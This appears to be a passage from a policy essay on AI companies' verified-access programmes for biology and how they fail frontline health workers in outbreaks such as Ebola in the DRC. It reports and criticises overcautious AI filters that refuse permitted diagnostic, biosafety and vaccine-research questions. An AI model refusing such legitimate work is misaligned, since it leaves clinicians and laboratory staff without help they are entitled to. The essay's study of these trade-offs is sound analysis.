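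OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two further routes to the same model. In the first, OpenAI sponsors access for vetted developers who build tools for work such as early detection, outbreak modelling and screening DNA orders. Universities, non-profits, companies and government-affiliated teams anywhere in the world can apply. The second gives access to selected US government and allied partners with approved public-health or biodefence missions. OpenAI does not say whether these partners pay.

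CEPI, which funds vaccine development for epidemic diseases, also has access, and OpenAI mentions the current Ebola outbreak as part of that work. Frontline workers could therefore benefit from GPT-Rosalind without using it, if it speeds up a vaccine or a developer uses it to build them a better surveillance tool, but neither would help a technician who needs help with a sample tonight.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved users access to Claude Mythos. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes it as an invitation-only trial in early September. By November, organisations doing beneficial biomedical research could apply, and Anthropic described the programme as "recently expanded".

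Approved users get safeguards designed for professional research and development, while Anthropic keeps all its other safeguards on. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic's developer guide confirms that Mythos 5.1 still runs classifiers covering the same categories as Fable's, so a verified scientist can still have a request blocked, though presumably less often. IntuitionLabs also notes that Anthropic has described its vetting only in general terms. This makes it harder for a hospital to judge whether to apply, since "biomedical research" may not include testing patients.

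It is also unclear whether the programme offers life scientists anything other than Mythos. In cybersecurity, Anthropic lets approved teams use several models with looser safeguards, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but its Mythos page has no such list for biology. A diagnostic laboratory rarely needs Anthropic's most capable model. An Opus model with a less sensitive filter would be enough for most of its questions and would be less useful to anyone who stole the login.

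| Programme | Who can apply | Countries | Cost | What approval gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with an approved biology purpose | No list in the terms | No programme fee stated | OpenAI's main models for the approved work |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations doing research with clear public benefit | Worldwide since 11 September | Published prices since 5 October | A specialist life-sciences model, including new versions |
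| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted developers; selected government partners | Developers worldwide; US and allied governments | OpenAI sponsors developers | GPT-Rosalind, with launch support for developers |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-sciences professionals and organisations | US organisations in September; no current list on the Mythos page | From $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written | Mythos, with safeguards set for professional research |

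OpenAI's announcements and terms give no renewal date for any of its three programmes, and Anthropic's Mythos page gives none for its programme. A fixed expiry date would close accounts that an organisation had forgotten, but it could also cut off a laboratory in the middle of an outbreak. A company that sets one should therefore let existing access continue while it considers a renewal.

Anthropic's price is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a laboratory. If the model reads 2,000 tokens (pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word) and writes 1,000 for each question, one question costs about 5.6 cents and twenty cost $1.12. Long attachments would raise the cost, but the time the hospital director spends on the application could easily cost more than months of questions. In August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions for a year (*Expanding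 our support for scientists*, 2026). These are ordinary subscriptions, and Mythos still requires approval.

### Matching answers to credentials

The companies' programmes mostly approve an organisation for a model or a broad set of activities. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes controlling access by category of knowledge instead. A company would work with specialists to sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide which credential a user needs for each one. Software would then check which category an answer falls in and whether the user has the credential for it.

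In Wybitul's example from biology, anyone can get basic knowledge, but instructions for CRISPR, a common gene-editing method, require an identity check. Existing services provide these checks for less than $2 per person. Questions about the proteins on a virus's surface require a biosafety certificate. If the user lacks the right credential, the system can explain which one they need. If the classifier's result is uncertain, the system might let the model answer but keep a more detailed record and review the answer before the user sees it.

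A company could sort answers by training a separate model for each level of access, but this would be expensive. It could also use classifiers like the ones Anthropic already runs. Wybitul makes a more original suggestion, which is to train a single model so that its virology knowledge sits in a separate module. When a question activates the module, software outside the model checks whether the user is authorised and stops the answer if they aren't. An attacker who kept the module from activating would also lose access to the knowledge inside it. The idea is appealing, but nobody had tested it when Wybitul wrote the paper.

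Verified access helps guard against people who split a harmful project into questions that each look harmless. The system would refuse ambiguous questions by default, so people without a credential would gain little by rewording them. It would also burden honest users whose questions a model would previously have answered. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries, but it could affect nearly every question from a technician in an Ebola laboratory.

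Wybitul also argues that verified access need not leave honest users worse off, because a company can ask for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse. This is right as long as the company does not change what it refuses. But a company with an access programme may feel freer to refuse more requests by default, since it can tell anyone who complains to apply for access.

Verification works by lowering *p*, the chance that the person asking has a harmful purpose. As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 10,000 people who ask a certain question mean harm, and that the checks admit 80% of honest applicants but only 5% of harmful ones. Among approved users, the chance of a harmful purpose is then

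*p* = (1 × 0.05) / (1 × 0.05 + 9,999 × 0.80) ≈ 1 in 160,000

The company would take about one-sixteenth as much risk for each honest person it helped. But *H*, the harm from answering someone who does mean harm, may rise, since approved scientists are better able to act on a dangerous answer. If this made the harm ten times as great, the sixteenfold improvement would shrink to 1.6-fold. That is a small benefit from checking credentials alone when the request is for help altering a virus. For help making a sample safe, *H* is small whoever asks, so a light check should be enough.

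Whether the proposal would help frontline workers depends mainly on which credentials a company accepts. Wybitul's example is a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens, which a BSL-4 laboratory can show but a district hospital laboratory cannot. If a company required that certificate, the district laboratory would fail a check meant to stop people from working with live virus, even though it only needs to inactivate the virus. A better rule would put inactivation in the middle category and accept proof that the laboratory is registered to test patients.

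A district clinician would rarely need a credential, because most questions about symptoms, fluids and isolation belong in the open category. For the few questions outside it, a medical licence would be a natural credential where the country keeps a register that a company can search. Wybitul does not mention medical licences, but they would fit the framework. Under OpenAI's biology programme, the clinician's employer would have to apply, and might not consider it worth the effort until the clinician had worked there for months.

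Verified access is hardest to arrange for volunteer responders. An identity check could confirm a volunteer's name, but not whether they know how to work safely or why they are asking. Wybitul values such checks mainly because they leave a record for investigators and deter some people from misusing the model. An identity check could therefore be enough for moderately sensitive questions. An aid organisation that sends a volunteer to a laboratory for six weeks could vouch for them and remove their access afterwards. Someone who helps bury the dead in their own village may have no organisation to vouch for them, so a company should let its model answer questions about safe burial and protective equipment for everyone.

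### Insiders, shared accounts and privacy

The scientists in Anthropic's five cases apparently had real jobs and relevant training, but those cannot rule out misuse. The risk also grows with the number of users. If each approved user had, to use an invented figure, a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the model in a year, the chance of at least one case would be about 0.1% at an institution with ten users and almost 5% at one with 500. A company would therefore want a short list of users, while a hospital in an outbreak wants to add people quickly.

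OpenAI's requirement to name a responsible person is useful if one employee misuses the access, because a colleague may notice before OpenAI does. It is much less useful if the institution itself is part of a weapons programme, because nobody there would report the misuse within 24 hours, or at all. OpenAI therefore still has to monitor how approved users behave and ask questions about unexpected work, even when the user's credentials are good.

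Shared logins make this monitoring harder. Staff on a night shift may use the same computer and account, so neither the hospital nor the company can tell who asked what. Separate logins solve the problem if the hospital can manage them. In Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, an organisation applies once, and its administrators can then assign places to individual users. A hospital with the same arrangement could add a visiting technician on the day they arrived, though the company would depend on the hospital to check that person properly.

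Verified access is harder to apply to a charity's chat service. If the charity is verified and passes the answers to thousands of community health workers, those workers benefit from a check that none of them has gone through. The charity could require each worker to sign in, and could limit the more sensitive categories to laboratory staff. An AI company would have good reason to insist on this, since the chikungunya researchers in Anthropic's report reached Claude through another company's platform.

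Verification also reduces privacy, because it links an institution, and sometimes a name, to a record of sensitive questions. By default, Anthropic applies its 30-day storage rule to Mythos too. Eligible cybersecurity customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic will store nothing can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic's system for keeping data with the customer is ready. The Mythos page lists no such exception for life scientists.

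A hospital that uses Fable under the storage exemption Anthropic introduced in September might have to give up some patient privacy to get fuller answers about its patients' samples. It could limit this loss of privacy by removing names and other identifying details from its questions, which is good practice with any AI model.

Even with patients' names removed, a record of one laboratory's questions could reveal a suspected Ebola case before the health ministry had confirmed it, which could cause panic or lead to early travel restrictions. Wybitul acknowledges the risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and tools that study usage without exposing individual conversations. Such tools are good for spotting general patterns, but a company that suspects a particular user will eventually have to let a person read what that user wrote. The contract should specify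 who can do this and when.

### Waiting times and the role of governments

OpenAI's application form gives no target time for a decision, and Anthropic's September announcement does not give the number of its "first participants". For its separate cybersecurity programme, Anthropic aims to send a decision or a request for more information within seven business days.

Even that speed would have been too slow for the start of the Ebola outbreak. If a laboratory in Bunia had applied to a biology programme with the same target on 5 May, the day of the first alert to WHO, it could have waited until 14 May, one day before the national laboratory confirmed Ebola. A request for more documents would have delayed the decision until after the confirmation. So hospitals and ministries need to apply before an outbreak begins, even though applying will seem least urgent then. A company could also provisionally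 approve a laboratory within hours for a narrow set of questions, such as those about diagnosis and biosafety, and complete the full review later. *H* is low for those questions, so a mistaken approval would do little damage.

The US government has more influence over Anthropic's programme than a hospital might expect. Anthropic developed the programme with the government, enrolled the first participants in partnership with it, and said in September that the two were coordinating to expand access to more domestic and international partners. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement whether officials choose the participants, check their names or only advise. After the export controls in June, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations once the government approved.

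A government can help vet applicants because it may know which laboratories have permission to hold dangerous pathogens, and its intelligence agencies may know that a respectable institute is connected to a weapons programme. A company is unlikely to learn that from an application form. But a government can refuse or delay access for reasons unrelated to biosecurity, and a health ministry abroad may not want US officials to see which of its laboratories are asking for help with Ebola. Anthropic could ease these concerns by publishing what information it shares with the government and who makes the final decision.

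## Who cannot get verified access, and what could be done about it?

For the first four months of the Ebola outbreak, nobody in the DRC could officially use Claude. People who opened it there saw a notice that it was not available in their region, as Mbaya (2026) describes in *The Quiet Competence of Being "Late" to the AI Party*. In late September, the country's Ministry of Digital Economy announced that Claude and its API had become available. Until then, the strictness of Claude's biology filter mattered only to people in Bunia who had found a way around the block. A laboratory there could have used OpenAI's models instead, since OpenAI lists the DRC as a supported country for its API.

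### Countries, owners and individuals

Someone who cannot open an ordinary account is unlikely to get a verified one, so access depends first on whether the provider supports that person's country. In April, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* left out 13 countries that were on OpenAI's list in the middle of the year: Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the DRC, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen. Most have had a recent war or insurgency, which makes outbreaks harder to control.

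Anthropic has since added at least two of the 13. Ethiopia gained access by 1 May, according to Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (2026), and the DRC followed in September. The best available evidence for November is a short report from a Russian state news agency, Sputnik's *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), which lists Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen among the countries still without access. It is unclear whether Anthropic has added the Central African Republic or South Sudan, which both border the DRC.

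| Country | Claude | OpenAI's API, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda | Available | Available |
| DRC | Available since late September 2026 | Available |
| Ethiopia | Available since about May 2026 | Available |
| Central African Republic, South Sudan | Not available in April, unclear since | Available |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar, Yemen | Not available in November | Available |
| China, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Syria, Venezuela | Not available in November | Not available |

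A charity cannot safely get round these lists by running a chat service from Geneva. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts for using its service outside the listed countries or for "offering access" there. If a charity let nurses in Syria use its tool, it could lose the account that its nurses in Uganda depend on.

Anthropic also turns away overseas companies controlled from unsupported places, under a policy that took effect on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). The rule behind that month's headlines dates from 2025, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). Sputnik reports that the rule covers an excluded organisation's staff wherever they work. If so, it would apply to the medical teams that Chinese institutions send to African hospitals, even in a country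 where everyone else on the ward can use Claude.

The clearest national limit on verified access for biology was on Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered in September only to a set of US organisations. By late November, Anthropic was inviting life-science researchers to apply for Mythos 5.2 without mentioning a country limit, but it does not seem to have announced that the limit is gone. A hospital outside the United States would have to apply to find out whether it is eligible. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, which has expanded abroad faster, shows that the company can vet foreign organisations when it decides to. That programme, Project Glasswing, gives selected organisations a Mythos model for defensive work, and Anthropic has extended it to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

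Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the US export controls in June required it to restrict access for foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. If it had been able to check, a Congolese epidemiologist working in Atlanta would have lost Fable 5 while an American colleague in Kampala kept it. Verification can therefore also hurt the people it is meant to help, because a company that knows who its users are can exclude them more selectively when a government orders it to.

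Many people work in biology in a supported country but have no institution that can apply for them. OpenAI's main biology programme approves only organisations. Anthropic wrote in September that Mythos was for "vetted individuals and organizations", but the sign-up form, *Claude Mythos access*, offers to tell applicants whether their organisation may be eligible. Even the free ordinary subscriptions in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* go only to a principal investigator (the leader of a research group) at an academic or non-profit institution, who can then add the rest of the laboratory. The head of a district hospital laboratory may never have led a research project, and so may not qualify.

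In July, a user called csernab complained in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* that OpenAI's verified access seemed to be open only to Americans, or at least hard for individuals to get. The replies mostly pointed to the application form. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, another user, who wanted help proofreading a manuscript, had tried to register as an individual without success. These are anonymous complaints on a company's forum, so they cannot show how many people have the problem. But they are consistent with the published terms, which don't obviously provide for people who work alone.

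### Who bears the cost, and who makes the rules

The same rule can burden some people much more than others. Blocking detailed questions about Lassa virus barely affects a hospital in Denmark, which may never see a case, but doctors in parts of Nigeria regularly have to consider Lassa fever as a diagnosis. The researcher who was designing a Lassa vaccine made this argument after two of three AI models limited their help. They support biological safeguards, but argue that companies write them for the whole world while scientists in poorer countries, working on diseases that circulate there, bear more of the burden.

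The first complaint in the OpenAI forum thread makes a similar point about Brazil, where scientists already have less access to computing, software and laboratory supplies. An AI model could have made up for some of that, so they lose more from a broad filter than a well-equipped group in Boston does. Neither writer offers data, but the argument fits what is known about false refusals, which cluster around dangerous pathogens, and about low-resource settings, where workers have fewer people to ask.

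Mbaya makes a different criticism, about general access to Claude rather than biology. Anthropic publishes the countries it serves and one condition about ownership, but not why a country is missing or what its government could do about it. The Congolese ministry credited its own official outreach to Anthropic for the country's access. A Congolese organisation called CENSWEB had also run a public campaign, "Claude for DRC", some weeks earlier. Outsiders can't tell whether either effort made the difference, so other countries seeking access don't know what would work.

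Mbaya contrasts this with a village network in South Africa's Eastern Cape. Residents set up their own internet provider after telecom companies largely ignored them, and the national regulator gave them a licensing exemption. Because the exemption was on record, other communities could ask for the same one. Mbaya also notes that Anthropic publicly explained why it suspended its newest models in June, but gave the DRC, with more than 100 million people, no explanation.

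Anthropic may have had good reasons. Mbaya lists several that could apply to any AI company, such as sanctions, tax registration, data-protection law and difficulty taking payments. But this is the easiest of the criticisms to answer, because Anthropic would only have to give its reason. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from learning that Claude was missing from a country because of a problem with card payments, whereas a company can argue that publishing its biology filter's rules would help attackers.

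The third criticism is that exclusion pushes people towards models with fewer safeguards, though nobody has counted how many switch. The Lassa researcher asks what a refusal achieves if another model answers the same question. The virologist in Taiwan who had no institutional account wrote that OpenAI's policy "forces me to switch to other AI services", and csernab wondered whether researchers would have to do the same.

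A country block can also make misuse harder to spot. People in the DRC got around the block there with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. According to Mbaya, they risked losing their accounts and everything in them, and some needed a friend abroad to pay. Anthropic's September threat report treated hidden locations as one reason for suspicion in its five biology cases. If every doctor in a country has to hide their location to use Claude, a hidden location is almost no evidence that a particular user is dangerous.

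### Indonesia's virus samples

Poorer countries have fought over access to pathogen information before, but last time they held the virus samples that richer countries wanted. By early 2007 Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, and it stopped sending virus samples to WHO's network of flu laboratories. Countries gave their samples to the network for free, and companies could then use the viruses to develop vaccines. Indonesia had learned that an Australian company made an experimental vaccine from an Indonesian strain without the country's permission. It expected richer countries to buy most of the vaccine supply in a pandemic.

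Siti Fadilah Supari, then Indonesia's health minister, argued that a country that supplied the virus should have a say in how others used it and a share of what they made from it. Opponents replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because laboratories could not tell whether the virus was changing. Both arguments were sound, which is probably why the two sides did not reach a settlement until 2011.

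That settlement, WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, uses standard contracts. Countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and manufacturers that receive them choose from a list of commitments, such as giving WHO part of the vaccine they produce in a pandemic. Companies that use the network also pay about half its annual running costs. There has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether the manufacturers would deliver the vaccines on time.

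The framework does not cover Ebola. In May 2025, WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement with a broader version of the same exchange. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. But the member states left the rules for sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex that they still had to negotiate, and the agreement opens for signature only after they adopt the annex. One dispute has been over whether people who download pathogen sequences should first have to register and accept conditions. Many African governments wanted this kind of identity check so that they could trace who profits from the data, while many scientists and richer countries preferred open access.

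Indonesia could bargain because WHO's laboratories needed its samples, but neither a district hospital in Ituri nor its government has similar bargaining power with an AI company. Health ministries do have a useful record of the questions their laboratories ask. When Anthropic revised its biology filter in August, it needed detailed descriptions of harmless uses. A ministry could supply thousands of real questions, with patients' details removed, in return for access on agreed terms. This would give both sides a reason to maintain the arrangement, though no company or ministry seems to have tried it.

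### What equal access would risk

People who live near outbreaks would also suffer most from a biological attack. A deliberately released virus that spread more easily than Bundibugyo would probably kill more people in the DRC than in a country with plenty of intensive-care beds and the money to buy vaccines early. A health worker in Bunia therefore has good reason to want AI systems to strictly refuse anyone seeking help to make a virus more dangerous. This is a strong argument against dropping the safeguards altogether, but it doesn't justify blocking advice on making a blood sample safe, because that refusal would also harm the health worker.

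Another reply, that most clinical questions need no special access, is largely right, at least since Anthropic narrowed its filter in August. It is weaker for laboratory staff, and it holds for nurses only if they can use the ordinary service.

The most serious worry is that easy checks in one region would attract people who want to misuse the models. If a company accepted a scanned letter from any hospital in a particular country, attackers elsewhere would soon send letters from that country. People already misuse Claude in places with weak institutions. PressAfrik's *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, which carries a report by the French broadcaster RFI, describes propaganda campaigns and mass-surveillance systems in several African countries, including the DRC. That misuse did not involve biology. It came to light before Claude was officially available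 in the DRC, so the country block had not prevented it.

This is a good argument for asking every applicant for equally strong evidence, but not for asking them all for the same documents. An American hospital laboratory can show a federal certificate that a company can look up in minutes. A Congolese laboratory might show that the health ministry has registered it, that INRB accepts its samples and that a charity has staff working there. This evidence takes longer to check, and someone has to pay for the time, but it could be just as convincing, and a forger would have to fool three organisations.

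### Letting someone else vouch

A company in California cannot easily tell whether a laboratory in Ituri is real, so it could rely on a sponsor that already knows the laboratory. The obvious sponsors are health ministries, WHO, medical charities and national public health institutes such as INRB. The sponsor would confirm who works at the laboratory and what they do, but the laboratory would still have to accept rules on use.

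Anthropic has already tried something close to this, working with the US government to enroll the first life scientists. No company appears to let African health ministries nominate their own laboratories. The forum proposals are even further from being tried. A doctoral student in the United States suggested that OpenAI check individuals once a year, using a background check, proof of training, publications and a questionnaire. The student conceded that the background check would be harder for colleagues abroad. Most laboratory technicians would also fail on publications, since few of them write papers.

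WHO's flu network, which was already running when Indonesia stopped sending samples, offers a better model. Governments designate national flu laboratories, WHO recognises them, and the network now includes well over 100 countries. An AI company could ask for the same two approvals before giving a laboratory verified access. The country's ministry knows which laboratories exist, and WHO has less reason to favour that country's institutions. Both could build on the existing system, but WHO would need extra money and staff, and an AI company that benefits from the checks should probably provide them.

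Vouching offers little protection when the government is itself the threat. The Soviet Union would presumably have vouched for Biopreparat's bioweapons scientists. Sponsorship should therefore give laboratories only the access they need for diagnosis, safety and patient care. Help with altering a virus would need a separate review of the project, regardless of the sponsor.

Ministries can also exclude people from verified access. A government at war may not want to recognise a clinic in rebel-held territory, and officials may favour the capital over other regions. In these areas, a medical charity would often be the better sponsor, because it hires and trains the staff and knows when they leave. If a laboratory could choose between a ministry and an approved charity, it would be harder for either one to deny it access.

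The contracts would have to change as well. Few sponsors would accept liability for other people's legal claims, as OpenAI requires, when they are sponsoring hundreds of laboratories and one dishonest technician could get them sued. The exemption for some government bodies would not help a charity, and might not help WHO, an intergovernmental body. A fairer contract would make the sponsor responsible for careful checks and prompt reporting, and leave the remaining risk with the company that sells the model.

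### Opening access first and reviewing it later

Many hospital record systems let a doctor with an urgent need open a file that would normally be restricted, such as that of a patient assigned to another ward. The doctor gives a reason, and someone checks the log afterwards. Staff call this "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. An AI company could similarly give an outbreak laboratory a few days of wider access immediately and review the conversations later.

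Audits of the hospital version are discouraging. In 2006, Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied access logs from a Norwegian hospital record system and found that staff used the exception so often that it had become routine. The reasons staff gave were often preset or uninformative, and the log was too large to realistically search for misuse. But the more informative reasons showed where the normal permissions were wrong, which would help a hospital fix them.

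The same thing could easily happen with an AI model. Suppose 500 laboratories have emergency access, each uses it 20 times a month, and each use takes ten minutes to review. The reviews would take almost 1,700 hours a month, enough work for about ten full-time specialists. If each laboratory used it once a month, one part-time reviewer could manage. So emergency access works only if the ordinary filter already lets most routine questions through, and a company should treat frequent use as a sign that its filter is too strict.

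Emergency access that is reviewed afterwards is also riskier for AI than for patient records. A nurse who opens a celebrity's file can lose her job, and that threat deters most people. Someone planning an attack may not care what a reviewer finds next week, because they already have the model's answer. Emergency access should therefore go only to organisations that the company or a sponsor has checked in advance, and it should never cover the most dangerous material.

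The emergency procedure would therefore have a fairly narrow use. If an answer is safe enough for anyone, the company should simply give it to everyone. The procedure would suit requests of intermediate risk, such as helping a known laboratory draft its written risk assessment or measure how much virus a sample contains. Health agencies already accept this kind of compromise with the tests themselves, as they did with RadiOne.

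A sponsor should be able to open emergency access when an outbreak is only suspected, for perhaps 72 hours, and then either renew it or let it lapse. If access opened only after a government confirmed an outbreak, it would have come too late for the laboratory in Bunia, which most needed help while its tests were still negative. No AI company seems to have tried this kind of emergency access for biology.

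### Appeals and published figures

OpenAI can suspend or end an organisation's biology access at its "sole discretion", and its terms do not mention an appeal. It can also change the terms by posting a new version online. Some of this is understandable, because a company that suspects an attack has to act before it hears the organisation's side. But a hospital that loses access by mistake needs a person to contact. The virologist in Taiwan described repeatedly trying an automated help service and never reaching a person.

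Appeals are common elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media sites and other online platforms, except the smallest, to let users appeal the removal of their posts, and it bars platforms from deciding those appeals by software alone. It also provides for outside bodies that can settle disputes. A laboratory with a patient's sample cannot wait a few weeks for an answer, as a user whose post was removed usually can.

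AI companies would need two kinds of appeal. For a single blocked question, the user could press a button that sends the whole conversation to a stronger model, which could use the context and reply within a minute. Attackers would press the button too, so the company would have to limit attempts and watch for people who kept rewording the same request. For a rejected application or a suspended account, a person should decide within a few days and give a reason. When the full reason would reveal how the company detects misuse, the company could still tell a hospital whether the problem was a missing document, the planned work or the hospital's country, so that the hospital would know whether to apply again.

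Companies should also publish their false-refusal rates by region, language and profession. None seems to have done so, although SecureBio's tests show that outsiders can measure a model's overall rate. The work is manageable if a company does not measure every group at once. It would need about 435 legitimate questions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-refusal rates of 5% and 10%. Covering ten languages and four professions would mean 40 groups, so specialists would have to judge about 17,400 questions.

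Studying language alone would be a much cheaper way to start. Researchers could translate the same few hundred questions into French, Swahili and Hausa, check the translations with local health workers, and compare how often each model refuses. Profession is harder to study because most accounts do not record it and many people would not want them to. A charity that knows its users' professions could supply that information without giving any names.

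An attacker would learn little from a refusal rate such as "8% of harmless questions in Swahili", provided the company did not say which questions were answered. The greater risk is that readers would misunderstand the regional figures. A country that a company does not serve has no refusals to count, so the DRC would have appeared to have no refusal problem until September. Each rate should therefore appear with the number of questions it is based on and a list of the countries the company does not serve.
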